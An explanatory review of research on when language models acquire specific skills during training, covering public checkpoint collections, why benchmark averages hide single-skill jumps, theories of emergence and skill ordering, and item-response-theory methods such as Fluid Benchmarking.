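# Tracking which skills a language model acquires during training

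## Why average scores can miss a new skill

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its predictions depend on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in small steps. The model learns skills such as using fractions or writing Python from its training material, without anyone writing the rules into its parameters. It picks up each skill at some point in a run that can last for weeks, and its developers find out mostly by testing.

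During training, developers save copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints, usually so that they can restart after a crash. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) points out that anyone who has the checkpoints can also study the model as it was when each one was saved. Researchers who do this look for skills, meaning kinds of task narrow enough to test on their own, such as adding fractions or turning a verb into its gerund. If a model gained a dangerous skill halfway through training, its developer might first notice by testing a checkpoint. Predicting the skill in advance is harder. Developers can forecast a model's loss, its average prediction error, with reasonable accuracy before training begins. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers have extended this success to some benchmarks, but that doing the same for capabilities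 and safety-relevant behaviour in general remains an open challenge.

### Training stages, benchmarks and elicitation

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of training in unusual detail. Its larger model has 32 billion parameters. During pretraining, the longest stage at about 45 days, the model learned to predict the next token across 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other text. Two shorter stages followed: midtraining, on text rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and an extension that taught the model to handle long documents. Post-training then took roughly nine days. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates worked examples. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts problems and is rewarded for success. The paper reports gains at each of these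 last three steps, so anyone who stops testing when pretraining ends will miss some of what the model learns.

The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions, called items, with a scoring rule. Most well-known benchmarks are aggregates, which combine results on many items and skills into one average. For example, MMLU covers 57 subjects, from mathematics to law, and its headline result is a single percentage.

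Scores also depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, fine-tuning or tool access used to bring out what a model can do. Elicitation can greatly change when a skill seems to appear. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 models, given a few examples in the prompt, scored close to zero on a test of short sums until they reached 13 billion parameters. It also reports that other researchers fine-tuned models from Google's LaMDA family to write out their intermediate working, which helped with eight-digit addition from 40 million parameters upwards. The comparison is loose because the model families and tests differ, but a low score can plainly reflect weak elicitation.

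A mid-run checkpoint can also score lower because its training run is unfinished. In *EvoLM* (2025), checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run consistently scored lower than separate models trained from start to finish on 20 and 40 billion tokens. Developers normally make smaller training adjustments towards the end of a run, and a mid-run checkpoint has not yet benefited from this. A developer who waits for a checkpoint to pass a test may therefore learn of a skill later than they would with a better test.

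### The public checkpoint collections

Three families of models supply most of the public evidence. The oldest is *Pythia*, from the research group EleutherAI (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). It includes eight sizes of model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained once on a standard body of text and once on a version with near-duplicates removed. All the models for a given version were trained on the same data in the same order. Each of the 16 models has 154 public checkpoints: one before training, ten in the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds nine more training runs for each size it covers, so researchers can check whether a pattern repeats when only the random starting conditions change.

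The second family is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. The first release, which *OLMo* (2024) describes, included more than 500 checkpoints, the training data, and tools for working out what the model had read by any given step. Olmo 3 adds checkpoints from every later training stage. The third family, LLM360, is a project of the company Petuum, the university MBZUAI and others. Its first two models were Amber, with 360 checkpoints, and CrystalCoder, with 143. *LLM360 K2* (2025) took the project up to 65 billion parameters. A typical recent study, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), uses all three families.

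Outsiders depend on these collections because they have few alternatives. Training a model from scratch is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing for their 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million at rental prices. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) documents that most developers of leading open models publish the final parameters but no intermediate checkpoints. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues wanted to check a finding on Meta's LLaMA models but could not get the checkpoints, so they read the numbers off the graphs in Meta's paper.

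This dependence limits what the field can claim. Liu and colleagues noted in 2023 that Pythia predates common practices such as training on trillions of tokens, and results from small open models may not carry over to the largest commercial ones. The spacing of checkpoints is another limit, because when a skill appears between two checkpoints, researchers can't date it more precisely than that interval. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) needed checkpoints close to step 1,000 and had to reject several collections. Olmo 3 has none between steps 0 and 1,000, and the SmolLM3 models have one only about every 94 billion tokens.

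### What an average does to one skill's jump

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 50 for each of 20 skills. Between two checkpoints, accuracy on one skill jumps from 0 to 90%, and accuracy on the other 19 stays the same. The model now answers 45 more items correctly, so its average score rises by 4.5 points.

A rise in the average is worth noticing only if it is large compared with the sampling error, which is how far a score would typically move if the benchmark's makers had drawn different items of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score p on n items marked right or wrong. This is 1.6 points for an average near 50% on 1,000 items. Combining the errors of two such scores by the simplest method gives a standard error of 2.2 points for their difference. The 4.5-point rise is about twice that, just large enough to notice,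 but it doesn't show which skill caused it.

If the 1,000 items instead cover 100 skills, with ten items each, the same jump in one skill adds nine correct answers. This raises the average by 0.9 points, which is well under half the sampling error, so nobody would notice it.

Better statistics make small gains somewhat easier to detect. Both checkpoints answer the same items, and an item that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, so comparing them item by item cancels part of the error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found across many benchmarks that the error of this paired difference is about as large as the error of a single score, which here is 1.6 points. The 4.5-point rise is then well above the error, while the 0.9-point rise is still only a little over half of it. Averaging several answers to each item helps more. On a coding benchmark of 164 items,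 Wang reduced the error from 6 points to between 1 and 2 by combining pairing with averaging. The same proportional reduction here would put the 0.9-point rise at the limit of what can be detected.

Scores also fluctuate between checkpoints during training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tracked one-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and found that scores varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints. A 0.9-point rise would be indistinguishable from that noise. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints reduces the noise but makes it harder to tell when the model acquired a skill. Some skills can also improve while others decline. During Amber's training, scores on two benchmarks rose steadily while the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, gradually fell. Averaging all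 three scores would have cancelled out part of these changes.

A new skill is much easier to see in the scores on its own items. In the 20-skill benchmark, those scores rise from 0 to 45 correct out of 50, a gain of 90 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two 50-item scores is at most 10 points. Even with ten items per skill, a move from 0 to 9 correct is about four times the largest possible standard error. The loss is also an average, taken over every token in the test text, so its smooth curve can hide abrupt gains that appear when researchers split the loss by example.

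Tracking skills separately can produce false alarms, though. Suppose a tester tracks 100 skills and flags any whose score rises by more than two standard errors. A score will rise that much by chance about 2.3% of the time, producing two or three false flags at each new checkpoint and about 350 over a run with as many checkpoints as Pythia's. Requiring the rise to persist at the next checkpoint would remove many of these false flags, but it would also delay the detection of real gains.

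### Does the sudden jump come from the metric?

The example assumed that a skill can jump from zero to 90%. Researchers have argued about this since 2022, when Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They listed dozens of cases. On MMLU, for example, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion scored far above chance. They argued that no one could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models.

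Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that many of the leaps come from the scoring rule. For example, if an answer counts only when all ten steps of a task succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task | Expected successes in 50 attempts |
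|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 5 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 17 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 30 |

When a model improves steadily on the individual steps of a task, its score on the whole task stays flat and then rises sharply. While per-step accuracy climbs from 0.50 to 0.70, a tester who runs the task 50 times would see almost no successes, even though the model has made a good part of the improvement it needs. The sharp bend comes from the metric, and the per-step score shows progress before the task score does.

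Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they replaced all-or-nothing marking with a count of wrong digits, the sudden jumps turned into smooth gains. When they kept the strict marking but generated many more test items, even the small models scored above chance. They also reviewed the claimed cases of sudden jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

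Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains, and they showed that the loss improved on six BIG-Bench tasks while accuracy stayed near chance. But they could not predict from the loss when accuracy would rise sharply. This limits the second lesson, because a per-step score gives useful notice only if the tester knows what the steps are and how success on them combines. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is false and use it as an approximation.

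Later work found sharp transitions that remain when the metric changes. Du and colleagues tracked models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters during training. On MMLU, a Chinese examination benchmark and two sets of mathematics problems, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The turning point remained when they reanalysed the two examination benchmarks with continuous measures, including the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. This evidence has limitations. One of the continuous measures, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold, though Du and colleagues argue that such a change need not mean better performance. MMLU is also an average, so if its 57 subjects counted equally, one of them could rise from 25% to 70% and lift the total by only 0.8 points.

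The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text. The model abruptly began to learn the biographies once it was large enough or they made up enough of the mixture, and the loss also changed abruptly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous statistics, such as word length and vocabulary, shifted together at one point in training, although these statistics do not identify a skill. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of abrupt change but not others. The emergent abilities survey also covers an objection from Krakauer and colleagues, who doubt that any performance curve, smooth or abrupt, can settle the question without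 an account of the mechanism inside the model.

The way to anticipate a dangerous skill depends on whether a sudden jump in score comes from the metric or from an abrupt change in the model. If the metric creates the jump, finer scoring will reveal progress earlier. If the change is real, finer scoring will show the same jump, and a warning has to come from some other measure that changes first.

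### What an early warning has to provide

To be useful, a warning has to identify the skill that is about to improve. In experiments by Du and colleagues, the same loss threshold, 2.2, preceded gains on exam questions and mathematics in both English and Chinese. A developer who saw the loss approach that threshold would have known that gains were coming, but not what to test for or which safeguard to prepare.

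A warning method also needs lead time, which is the amount of training between the warning and when the skill appears. Researchers usually count this in tokens, which can make a method look more useful than it is. At the average pace of Olmo 3's pretraining, 100 billion tokens of notice is about 19 hours.

The third requirement is a known rate of false alarms, meaning warnings in runs where the skill never arrives. A developer needs to know this rate before pausing an expensive run because of a warning. Estimating it requires runs with and without the skill, and predictions written down before the outcome is known. Barez and colleagues found that nearly all the evidence for early signals inside models is retrospective. Researchers study a finished model, identify what came before the skill, and trace it back through the saved checkpoints.

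## Theories of how skills accumulate during training

A developer who wants advance warning of a skill needs to know what tends to come before it. Theories differ on whether the order in which models learn skills depends on how often the training text requires a skill, which other skills the model already has, or how simple a solution the network can find, so each theory gives the developer something different to watch.

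### Skills ranked by frequency of use

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible units called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks at any moment. One quantum might be the ability to retrieve a fact or continue a numbered sequence. Some quanta help with far more predictions than others, and the model learns the most useful ones first.

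They rank the quanta by frequency and assume that the kth one helps with a share p_k of predictions, proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. In the simplest version, each prediction depends on one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on the prediction from b to a. A model with the first n quanta then has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a) × (the sum of p_k over every k greater than n).

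The sum is the share of predictions that need a quantum the model hasn't learned yet. It shrinks roughly in proportion to n^−α, because summing the tail of k^−(α+1) gives nearly the same result as integrating it. The reducible loss, the part that more learning can remove, therefore follows a smooth curve even though each gain is a separate jump.

If α is 1, for example, the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which sum to about 1.645. Michaud and colleagues also suggest that the time needed to learn the kth quantum may be proportional to 1/p_k, in which case it takes k² times as long as the first.

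| Quanta learned | Reducible loss remaining | Share of the original removed by the next quantum | Time to learn the next quantum (first = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60.8% | 1 |
| 1 | 39.2% | 15.2% | 4 |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.5% | 121 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.006% | 10,201 |

The eleventh quantum completely changes how the model handles the predictions that need it, but those are only 0.5% of the total. A model can therefore learn a whole skill with almost no visible change in its average loss. New skills may be even harder to see in the loss of real language models. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 using six sizes of Pythia model. At that value, more than half of the reducible loss would remain after 1,000 quanta, and the next one would remove less than 0.005%.

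Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that had to learn 500 tasks. Each task was to determine whether the number of 1s in three particular positions of a 100-bit string was odd or even, and some tasks appeared much more often than others. The networks learned individual tasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. In language models, however, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once, so if discrete skills (quanta) exist, most predictions use several. Michaud and colleagues describe the assumption that skills are discrete as probably their riskiest.

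If frequency sets the timing, a developer could forecast when a model will learn a skill by estimating how often that skill would help predict the training text. A skill that helps with one token in a million would take 1,000 times as long to learn as one that helps with one in a thousand. This frequency is hard to estimate. For hacking, a developer would need to know how often the ability to hack makes the next word easier to predict, not just how many pages mention hacking.

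### Combinations of skills

Most tasks people care about need several skills at once. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, describe a graph that links each passage of text to the skills needed to understand it. For example, a passage might say that councillors refused protesters a permit because "they" feared violence. To understand it, a reader has to work out who "they" refers to, follow a causal explanation and know something about protests.

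Arora and Goyal assume that the graph is random, with each passage requiring k skills drawn independently of one another. They also assume that multiple-choice questions about the passages capture what the model misunderstands, so that errors on them track the model's excess loss, which is the loss above the minimum set by the unpredictability of language. They rely on scaling laws rather than modeling the training process. These laws are measured relationships between a model's loss, its size and the amount of training data. Under the law they use, increasing both parameters and data tenfold roughly halves the excess loss.

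Because the lines are random, errors cannot be concentrated in too many skills. Suppose a model fails on 5% of passages and each passage needs eight skills. The theorem guarantees that, for at least 80% of skills, the model fails on no more than about 17% of the passages that need them. This holds whichever passages the model gets wrong.

The result about combinations follows from grouping passages together. If the excess loss falls to 1/m of its earlier value, the guarantee that held for single skills now holds for combinations of m skills. In the example, halving the excess loss would extend the guarantee to pairs of skills, and halving it again would extend it to groups of four. Competence at combinations therefore follows soon after competence at single skills and improves gradually.

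Arora and Goyal's theory implies that a model can combine skills in ways it never saw in training. In their example, 10,000 skills form about 10³² groups of eight. A model trained on 10¹³ tokens can have met only a tiny fraction of these groups, but according to the theory it could handle most of them. If this is right, a developer can't rule out a dangerous skill that combines several simpler ones just because the training data contains no example of it.

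The guarantee is less useful for tracking a single skill. It covers most skills or combinations of skills, but a dangerous one could be among those it leaves out. It also applies only to text like the training data. The assumption that each passage needs a random set of skills is doubtful too, since a passage that needs one virology skill is much more likely than a recipe to need another. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as science or coding, but their theory cannot predict how fast the loss will fall within each cluster.

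### Prerequisites, jumps and plateaus

Arora and Goyal's theory doesn't include prerequisites, the simpler skills that a model must learn before more advanced ones. Nayak and Varshney (2024) add them in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* by arranging skills in levels. A model learns concepts from text, and it acquires an advanced skill only when it has all of that skill's prerequisites from the level below and at least one related concept. For example, long division might require multiplication, subtraction and the concept of a remainder.

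In the same theory, a model can combine any two skills that are connected by a chain of links. Two skills at the same level are linked if the training text brings their concepts together often enough and the model has the prerequisites for both. In a random network, linked skills form only small, isolated groups until the average number of links per skill reaches one. Above that average, one large group begins to include much of the network. If the average number of links is c, the share g of skills in the large group satisfies g = 1 − e^(−cg). The model's success rate on a task that needs m skills is at least g^m.

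| Average links per skill | Share of skills in the large group | Minimum success on a five-skill task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |

A modest increase in links thus produces a large jump in performance. Prerequisites delay the same jump at higher levels. If two advanced skills have three prerequisites each, and the large group at the level below contains 80% of that level's skills, the chance that all six prerequisites are in the group is 0.8⁶, or 26%. Links between advanced skills therefore stay scarce until the model has nearly completed the level below.

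Plateaus appear when a task draws on skills from widely separated levels. In a simulation with 100 levels, Nayak and Varshney used a task whose skills clustered around levels 20, 60 and 95. Accuracy rose as each cluster became available and stayed flat in between. A model whose score levels off has therefore not necessarily reached its limit. If the theory is right, testing for the missing prerequisite skills would be more informative than repeating the same test.

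This theory describes models of increasing size, each trained with a larger computing budget. It leaves out training time, so applying it to the checkpoints of one run requires assuming that more training has the same effect as a larger budget. Nayak and Varshney also chose the levels and prerequisites for their simulations rather than measuring them in a real model.

### Simple functions first

A separate line of research starts from the training procedure. The standard method, gradient descent, moves the parameters at each step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Networks trained this way often learn simple functions before complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias.

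*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) uses saddle points to explain why networks learn in steps. At a saddle point, the loss is momentarily flat but still falls in some directions. A network that starts with small parameters behaves at first as if it had only one or a few working units, such as neurons or attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens). It learns the best solution available with those units and slows down near a saddle point. Another unit then grows until it is large enough to matter, the loss drops, and the process repeats. This pattern of plateaus and drops is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

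The cause of plateaus during training depends on the network. The simplest networks, whose output is a linear function of their input, learn the strongest pattern in the data fastest. When Zhang and colleagues made all the patterns equally strong, every plateau except the first disappeared. In a simplified attention network, the head with the largest starting parameters grows faster than the others. Equalising the patterns shortened this network's plateaus without removing them, and adding heads also shortened them.

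The theory gives developers a reason to look inside a model during a plateau, because parameters can be growing before the loss improves. But Zhang and colleagues analysed these dynamics only in two-layer networks, and "simple" here means achievable with few units. Nobody knows how many units a model needs to write a phishing email, so the theory can't yet predict the order in which models learn practical skills.

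Frequency may also explain part of the pattern. Language models' predictions follow overall word frequencies very early in training, and the models soon learn which word tends to follow which. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* points out that this may reflect a bias towards frequent patterns, if simple patterns are also the common ones.

The order can also change with the optimizer, the rule that turns each measured error into a parameter update. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) studied Muon, a newer optimizer that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 used. In their analysis of linear networks, gradient descent learns patterns one at a time, strongest first. A simplified form of Muon learns all of them at the same speed, so the weakest patterns finish first. In an experiment with a small two-layer transformer, the full version of Muon also did worse than gradient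 descent at extending a counting rule to a step size missing from the training data. The researchers did not test large models, but their results suggest that developers should recheck the order of learning when they change optimizers.

### Telling frequency and prerequisites apart

The theories differ most on whether skills depend on one another. In the quantization model, skills are independent, although Michaud and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a hierarchy might be more realistic. In Nayak and Varshney's model, a language model cannot learn an advanced skill without its prerequisites.

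The order in which a model learns skills does not show whether the earlier skills came first because they are more common in the training data or because later skills depend on them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) shows that either cause can make networks learn tasks one after another. Addition probably appears in more text than algebra does, and algebra also uses it, so both explanations predict that a model will learn addition first. The orders measured on public checkpoints, such as those in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, fit either explanation.

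A better test removes the prerequisites from the training data while keeping the composite skill. If skills are independent, the model should learn the composite skill just as quickly without them. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, ran this test with four odd-or-even tasks on four bits each and a composite task on all 16 bits. Every training batch contained 2,000 composite examples. Within two billion samples, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task when the batches also included the four component tasks, compared with none of 40 when they didn't. Frequency alone cannot explain this result, though the researchers describe the task as fairly contrived and do not know whether real skills show such a strong effect.

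Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine the two explanations. They derive that a skill's learning time is approximately proportional to its difficulty, given what the model already knows, divided by the share of examples that need it. Suppose a prerequisite has a difficulty of 10 and appears in 1% of examples, so it takes 10/0.01, or 1,000 units, to learn. A composite skill with a difficulty of 100 from scratch would take 5,000 units if it appeared in 2% of examples, so the model would learn the prerequisite first, which would make the rest of the composite skill easier. If the composite skill appeared in 20% of examples, it would take only 500 units, and the model would learn it directly.

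Their experiments showed both effects. Among 64 odd-or-even tasks of equal difficulty, the networks generally learned the more common ones first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. Minniti and colleagues then built tasks in two levels and varied how often the upper-level tasks appeared. When upper-level tasks were 1.1 times as common as their lower-level prerequisites, the networks learned the lower level first. When they were five times as common, the networks learned most of the upper-level tasks first, so a developer waiting for the prerequisites would have had no warning of those tasks.

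Researchers can also estimate which skills depend on which by training models on different mixtures of data, but they have to choose the candidate skills first. None of these theories specifies the skills in advance. Arora and Goyal assume that a list of skills exists, but their proofs don't depend on what is on it, and the skills in Nayak and Varshney's model are unlabelled points in a network. Michaud and colleagues found some quanta in the smallest Pythia model by grouping tokens that would change its parameters in similar ways if it were trained on them. However, they used only tokens that the model already predicted well, so their method identifies a skill after the model has learned it.

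## Measuring ability from individual test answers

Developers usually score each checkpoint by the percentage of test items it answers correctly, which gives every item the same weight. An item that nearly every model gets right, or one whose official answer is wrong, counts as much as one that separates strong models from weak ones. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for testing people, uses the same answers to estimate how hard and how informative each item is, and to place all test takers on one scale of ability.

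### Difficulty, discrimination and guessing

In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, each test taker has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty b. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

A test taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance. The two-parameter model adds discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the chance rises around that point:

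P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, the chance is 18% at θ = −1, 50% at θ = 0 and 82% at θ = 1. If a were only 0.5, the three figures would be 38%, 50% and 62%, so a right answer would tell the tester much less. The three-parameter model adds a guessing parameter, c, which is the chance that a test taker with very low ability gets the item right anyway:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

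With four options and c = 0.25, the first item's figures become 39%, 63% and 86%.

*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases, calibration and scoring. In calibration, the tester collects right and wrong answers from many models and estimates the abilities and item parameters that make all the answers most probable. The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so testers usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. In scoring, the tester keeps the item parameters fixed and estimates the ability θ that best fits a new model's answers.

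Suppose a new checkpoint answers three items, all with a = 1.5, whose difficulties are −1, 0 and 1. It gets the first two right and the third wrong. The probability of this pattern is 9% for a checkpoint with θ = −1, 33% at θ = 0, 39% at θ = 1 and 17% at θ = 2. It peaks at 42% when θ is about 0.62, so that is the estimate. If the checkpoint had answered all three correctly, the probability would keep rising with θ, so there would be no peak to use as the estimate. Testers therefore add a prior, an initial assumption about which abilities are likely, which pulls extreme estimates towards the middle.

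Two checkpoints with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates. In the two-parameter model, if both checkpoints answer the same items, each one's estimate depends only on the total discrimination of the items it got right. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) warns that confusing ability in this sense with accuracy leads to misinterpretation.

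### Choosing items to suit the checkpoint

Fisher information measures how precisely one answer pins down θ. In the two-parameter model it is

I = a²P(1 − P).

The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from the items. For the three-item test above, it is 0.94, so the estimate of 0.62 is very rough. The table shows how much information one item (a = 1.5, b = 0) contributes at different abilities, with and without guessing.

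| Ability θ | Chance correct, no guessing | Information, no guessing | Chance correct, c = 0.25 | Information, c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5% | 0.10 | 29% | 0.01 |
| −1 | 18% | 0.34 | 39% | 0.12 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 63% | 0.34 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.34 | 86% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.10 | 96% | 0.08 |

If test takers cannot get an item right by guessing, it is most informative when its difficulty matches their ability. Fifty items like this one would measure a checkpoint at θ = 0 with a standard error of 0.19. For a checkpoint at θ = −2, the standard error would be 0.44, and the tester would need about 280 such items to reduce it to 0.19. Guessing makes estimates for weak checkpoints even less precise, because most of their correct answers to hard items are luck.

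A model changes so much during training that no fixed set of items suits it throughout. Adaptive testing instead chooses each item based on the model's previous answers. The tester starts with a rough estimate of θ, gives the model the item with the highest information at that estimate, updates the estimate from the answer, and repeats. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applied this to OLMo1-7B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations for short passages. Every checkpoint started with the same item. The earliest checkpoints got it wrong and received easier items next, while later ones got it right and received harder items.

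The tester can also end the test once the standard error is small enough. Hofmann and colleagues stopped when it fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. Reaching that threshold took about 20 items at the start of OLMo1-7B's training and more than 80 midway through.

### Fluid Benchmarking on six training runs

Hofmann and colleagues call their method Fluid Benchmarking. They fitted a two-parameter model to each of six benchmarks, using the answers of 102 pretrained language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The benchmarks were HellaSwag, ARC Challenge, MMLU, TruthfulQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and WinoGrande (sentences with an ambiguous pronoun). They then tested checkpoints from six pretraining runs whose model families they had left out of the fitting: 73 from Amber, 83 from OLMo1-7B, 94 from OLMo2-7B, 78 from each of two Pythia models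 and 61 from K2-65B.

They judged each scoring method in three ways. For validity, they used the score on one benchmark to predict a model's rank on another that tests the same capability, and measured how many places the prediction was off. For step-to-step variance, they added up the sizes of the rises and falls between checkpoints and divided by the net change over the run, so a steadily rising curve scores about 1. For saturation, they calculated the rank correlation between training time and score, which is 1 if every checkpoint scores higher than the one before.

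The Fluid Benchmarking paper compares its method with accuracy on random items, IRT ability estimated from random items, and five published methods. Anchor Points picks representative items from clusters. tinyBenchmarks and metabench use IRT to choose a fixed subset. SMART and MAGI supply harder versions of ARC Challenge and MMLU. Each cell below gives the result for that row's method, followed by the result for Fluid Benchmarking.

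| Method | Items per benchmark | Rank distance (lower is better) | Total variation (lower is better) | Rank correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 100 | 16.9 / 8.7 | 19.8 / 6.1 | 0.64 / 0.85 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 100 | 10.6 / 8.7 | 17.8 / 6.1 | 0.71 / 0.85 |
| Anchor Points | 10 | 20.0 / 10.1 | 28.3 / 10.7 | 0.48 / 0.76 |
| Anchor Points | 50 | 15.2 / 8.8 | 19.1 / 6.5 | 0.62 / 0.86 |
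| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 9.8 / 8.7 | 30.5 / 6.1 | 0.69 / 0.85 |
| metabench | 143 on average | 8.7 / 8.6 | 17.9 / 5.5 | 0.79 / 0.85 |
| SMART | 460 | 15.9 / 14.0 | 10.0 / 2.8 | 0.88 / 0.97 |
| MAGI | 1,848 | 14.5 / 8.3 | 20.4 / 4.8 | 0.64 / 0.77 |
| Whole benchmark, accuracy | All (Fluid: 500) | 9.1 / 8.3 | 23.8 / 4.9 | 0.85 / 0.88 |

Fluid Benchmarking performed best in every comparison, though it only narrowly beat metabench on validity. Most of the gain in validity comes from estimating ability instead of accuracy, but choosing items adaptively accounts for most of the smoothness. With 500 random items, IRT ability varied slightly more between checkpoints than accuracy did (10.9 against 10.2).

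The variance figures need careful interpretation because the measure divides by the net change over a run, so small fluctuations produce a very large number if a model barely improves. That probably explains why accuracy on whole benchmarks scored worse (23.8) than accuracy on 500 random items (10.2), despite having less sampling error. On MMLU, where some of these models stay close to guessing, 100 random items gave a variation of 49.7, compared with 6.3 for Fluid Benchmarking.

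Fluid Benchmarking also helps late in training. Over the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's run, accuracy on 500 HellaSwag items showed no consistent rise, while estimated ability kept improving. The method also avoids faulty items, because their low discrimination means they provide little information about ability. A random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for Fluid Benchmarking.

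A smoother curve lets a developer notice a real improvement sooner. But Hofmann and colleagues did not test whether estimated ability rises before accuracy does, or whether it signals that a model is acquiring a particular skill.

### What one ability score hides

A single score can even move in the wrong direction. When Hofmann and colleagues first fitted one ability across all six benchmarks, Amber's estimated ability rose during training even though its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell. The fit had given most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend, which hid the decline. This risk is built into the method because discrimination measures how well an item agrees with the ability that the other items measure. An item that depends on a skill that develops separately will tend to look like a poor item.

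They avoided this problem by fitting each benchmark separately, but a benchmark such as MMLU still covers many subjects. Allowing two to five abilities within each benchmark did not consistently improve the fit. Truong and colleagues had more success when they set the divisions themselves. Using 172 models and 22 datasets, they measured how well IRT could predict held-out answers, scored as the chance of ranking a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The score rose from 0.83 with one ability per model to 0.87 with a separate ability for each dataset. One ability per model therefore gives most of the benefit and fits well overall, but it can still fit a small group of items poorly.

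A single ability score may not be enough to describe mathematical skill. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, analysed about 6,500 models on MMLU, one subject at a time. A single component explained 64% of the variation across items in high school psychology, but only 26% in abstract algebra and 21% in high school mathematics. Their fit gave 121 of the 270 high school mathematics items a discrimination of zero, so almost half the test has no effect on the ability score for that subject. However, the items were hard for these models, and widespread guessing could produce the same pattern as several separate skills.

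Adaptive testing can make a narrow skill even harder to detect. For a checkpoint at θ = 0, an item with a = 1.5 and b = 3 has information of only 0.02, so the test will rarely select it. If the checkpoint has just gained a skill that only such items require, the adaptive test will probably miss it.

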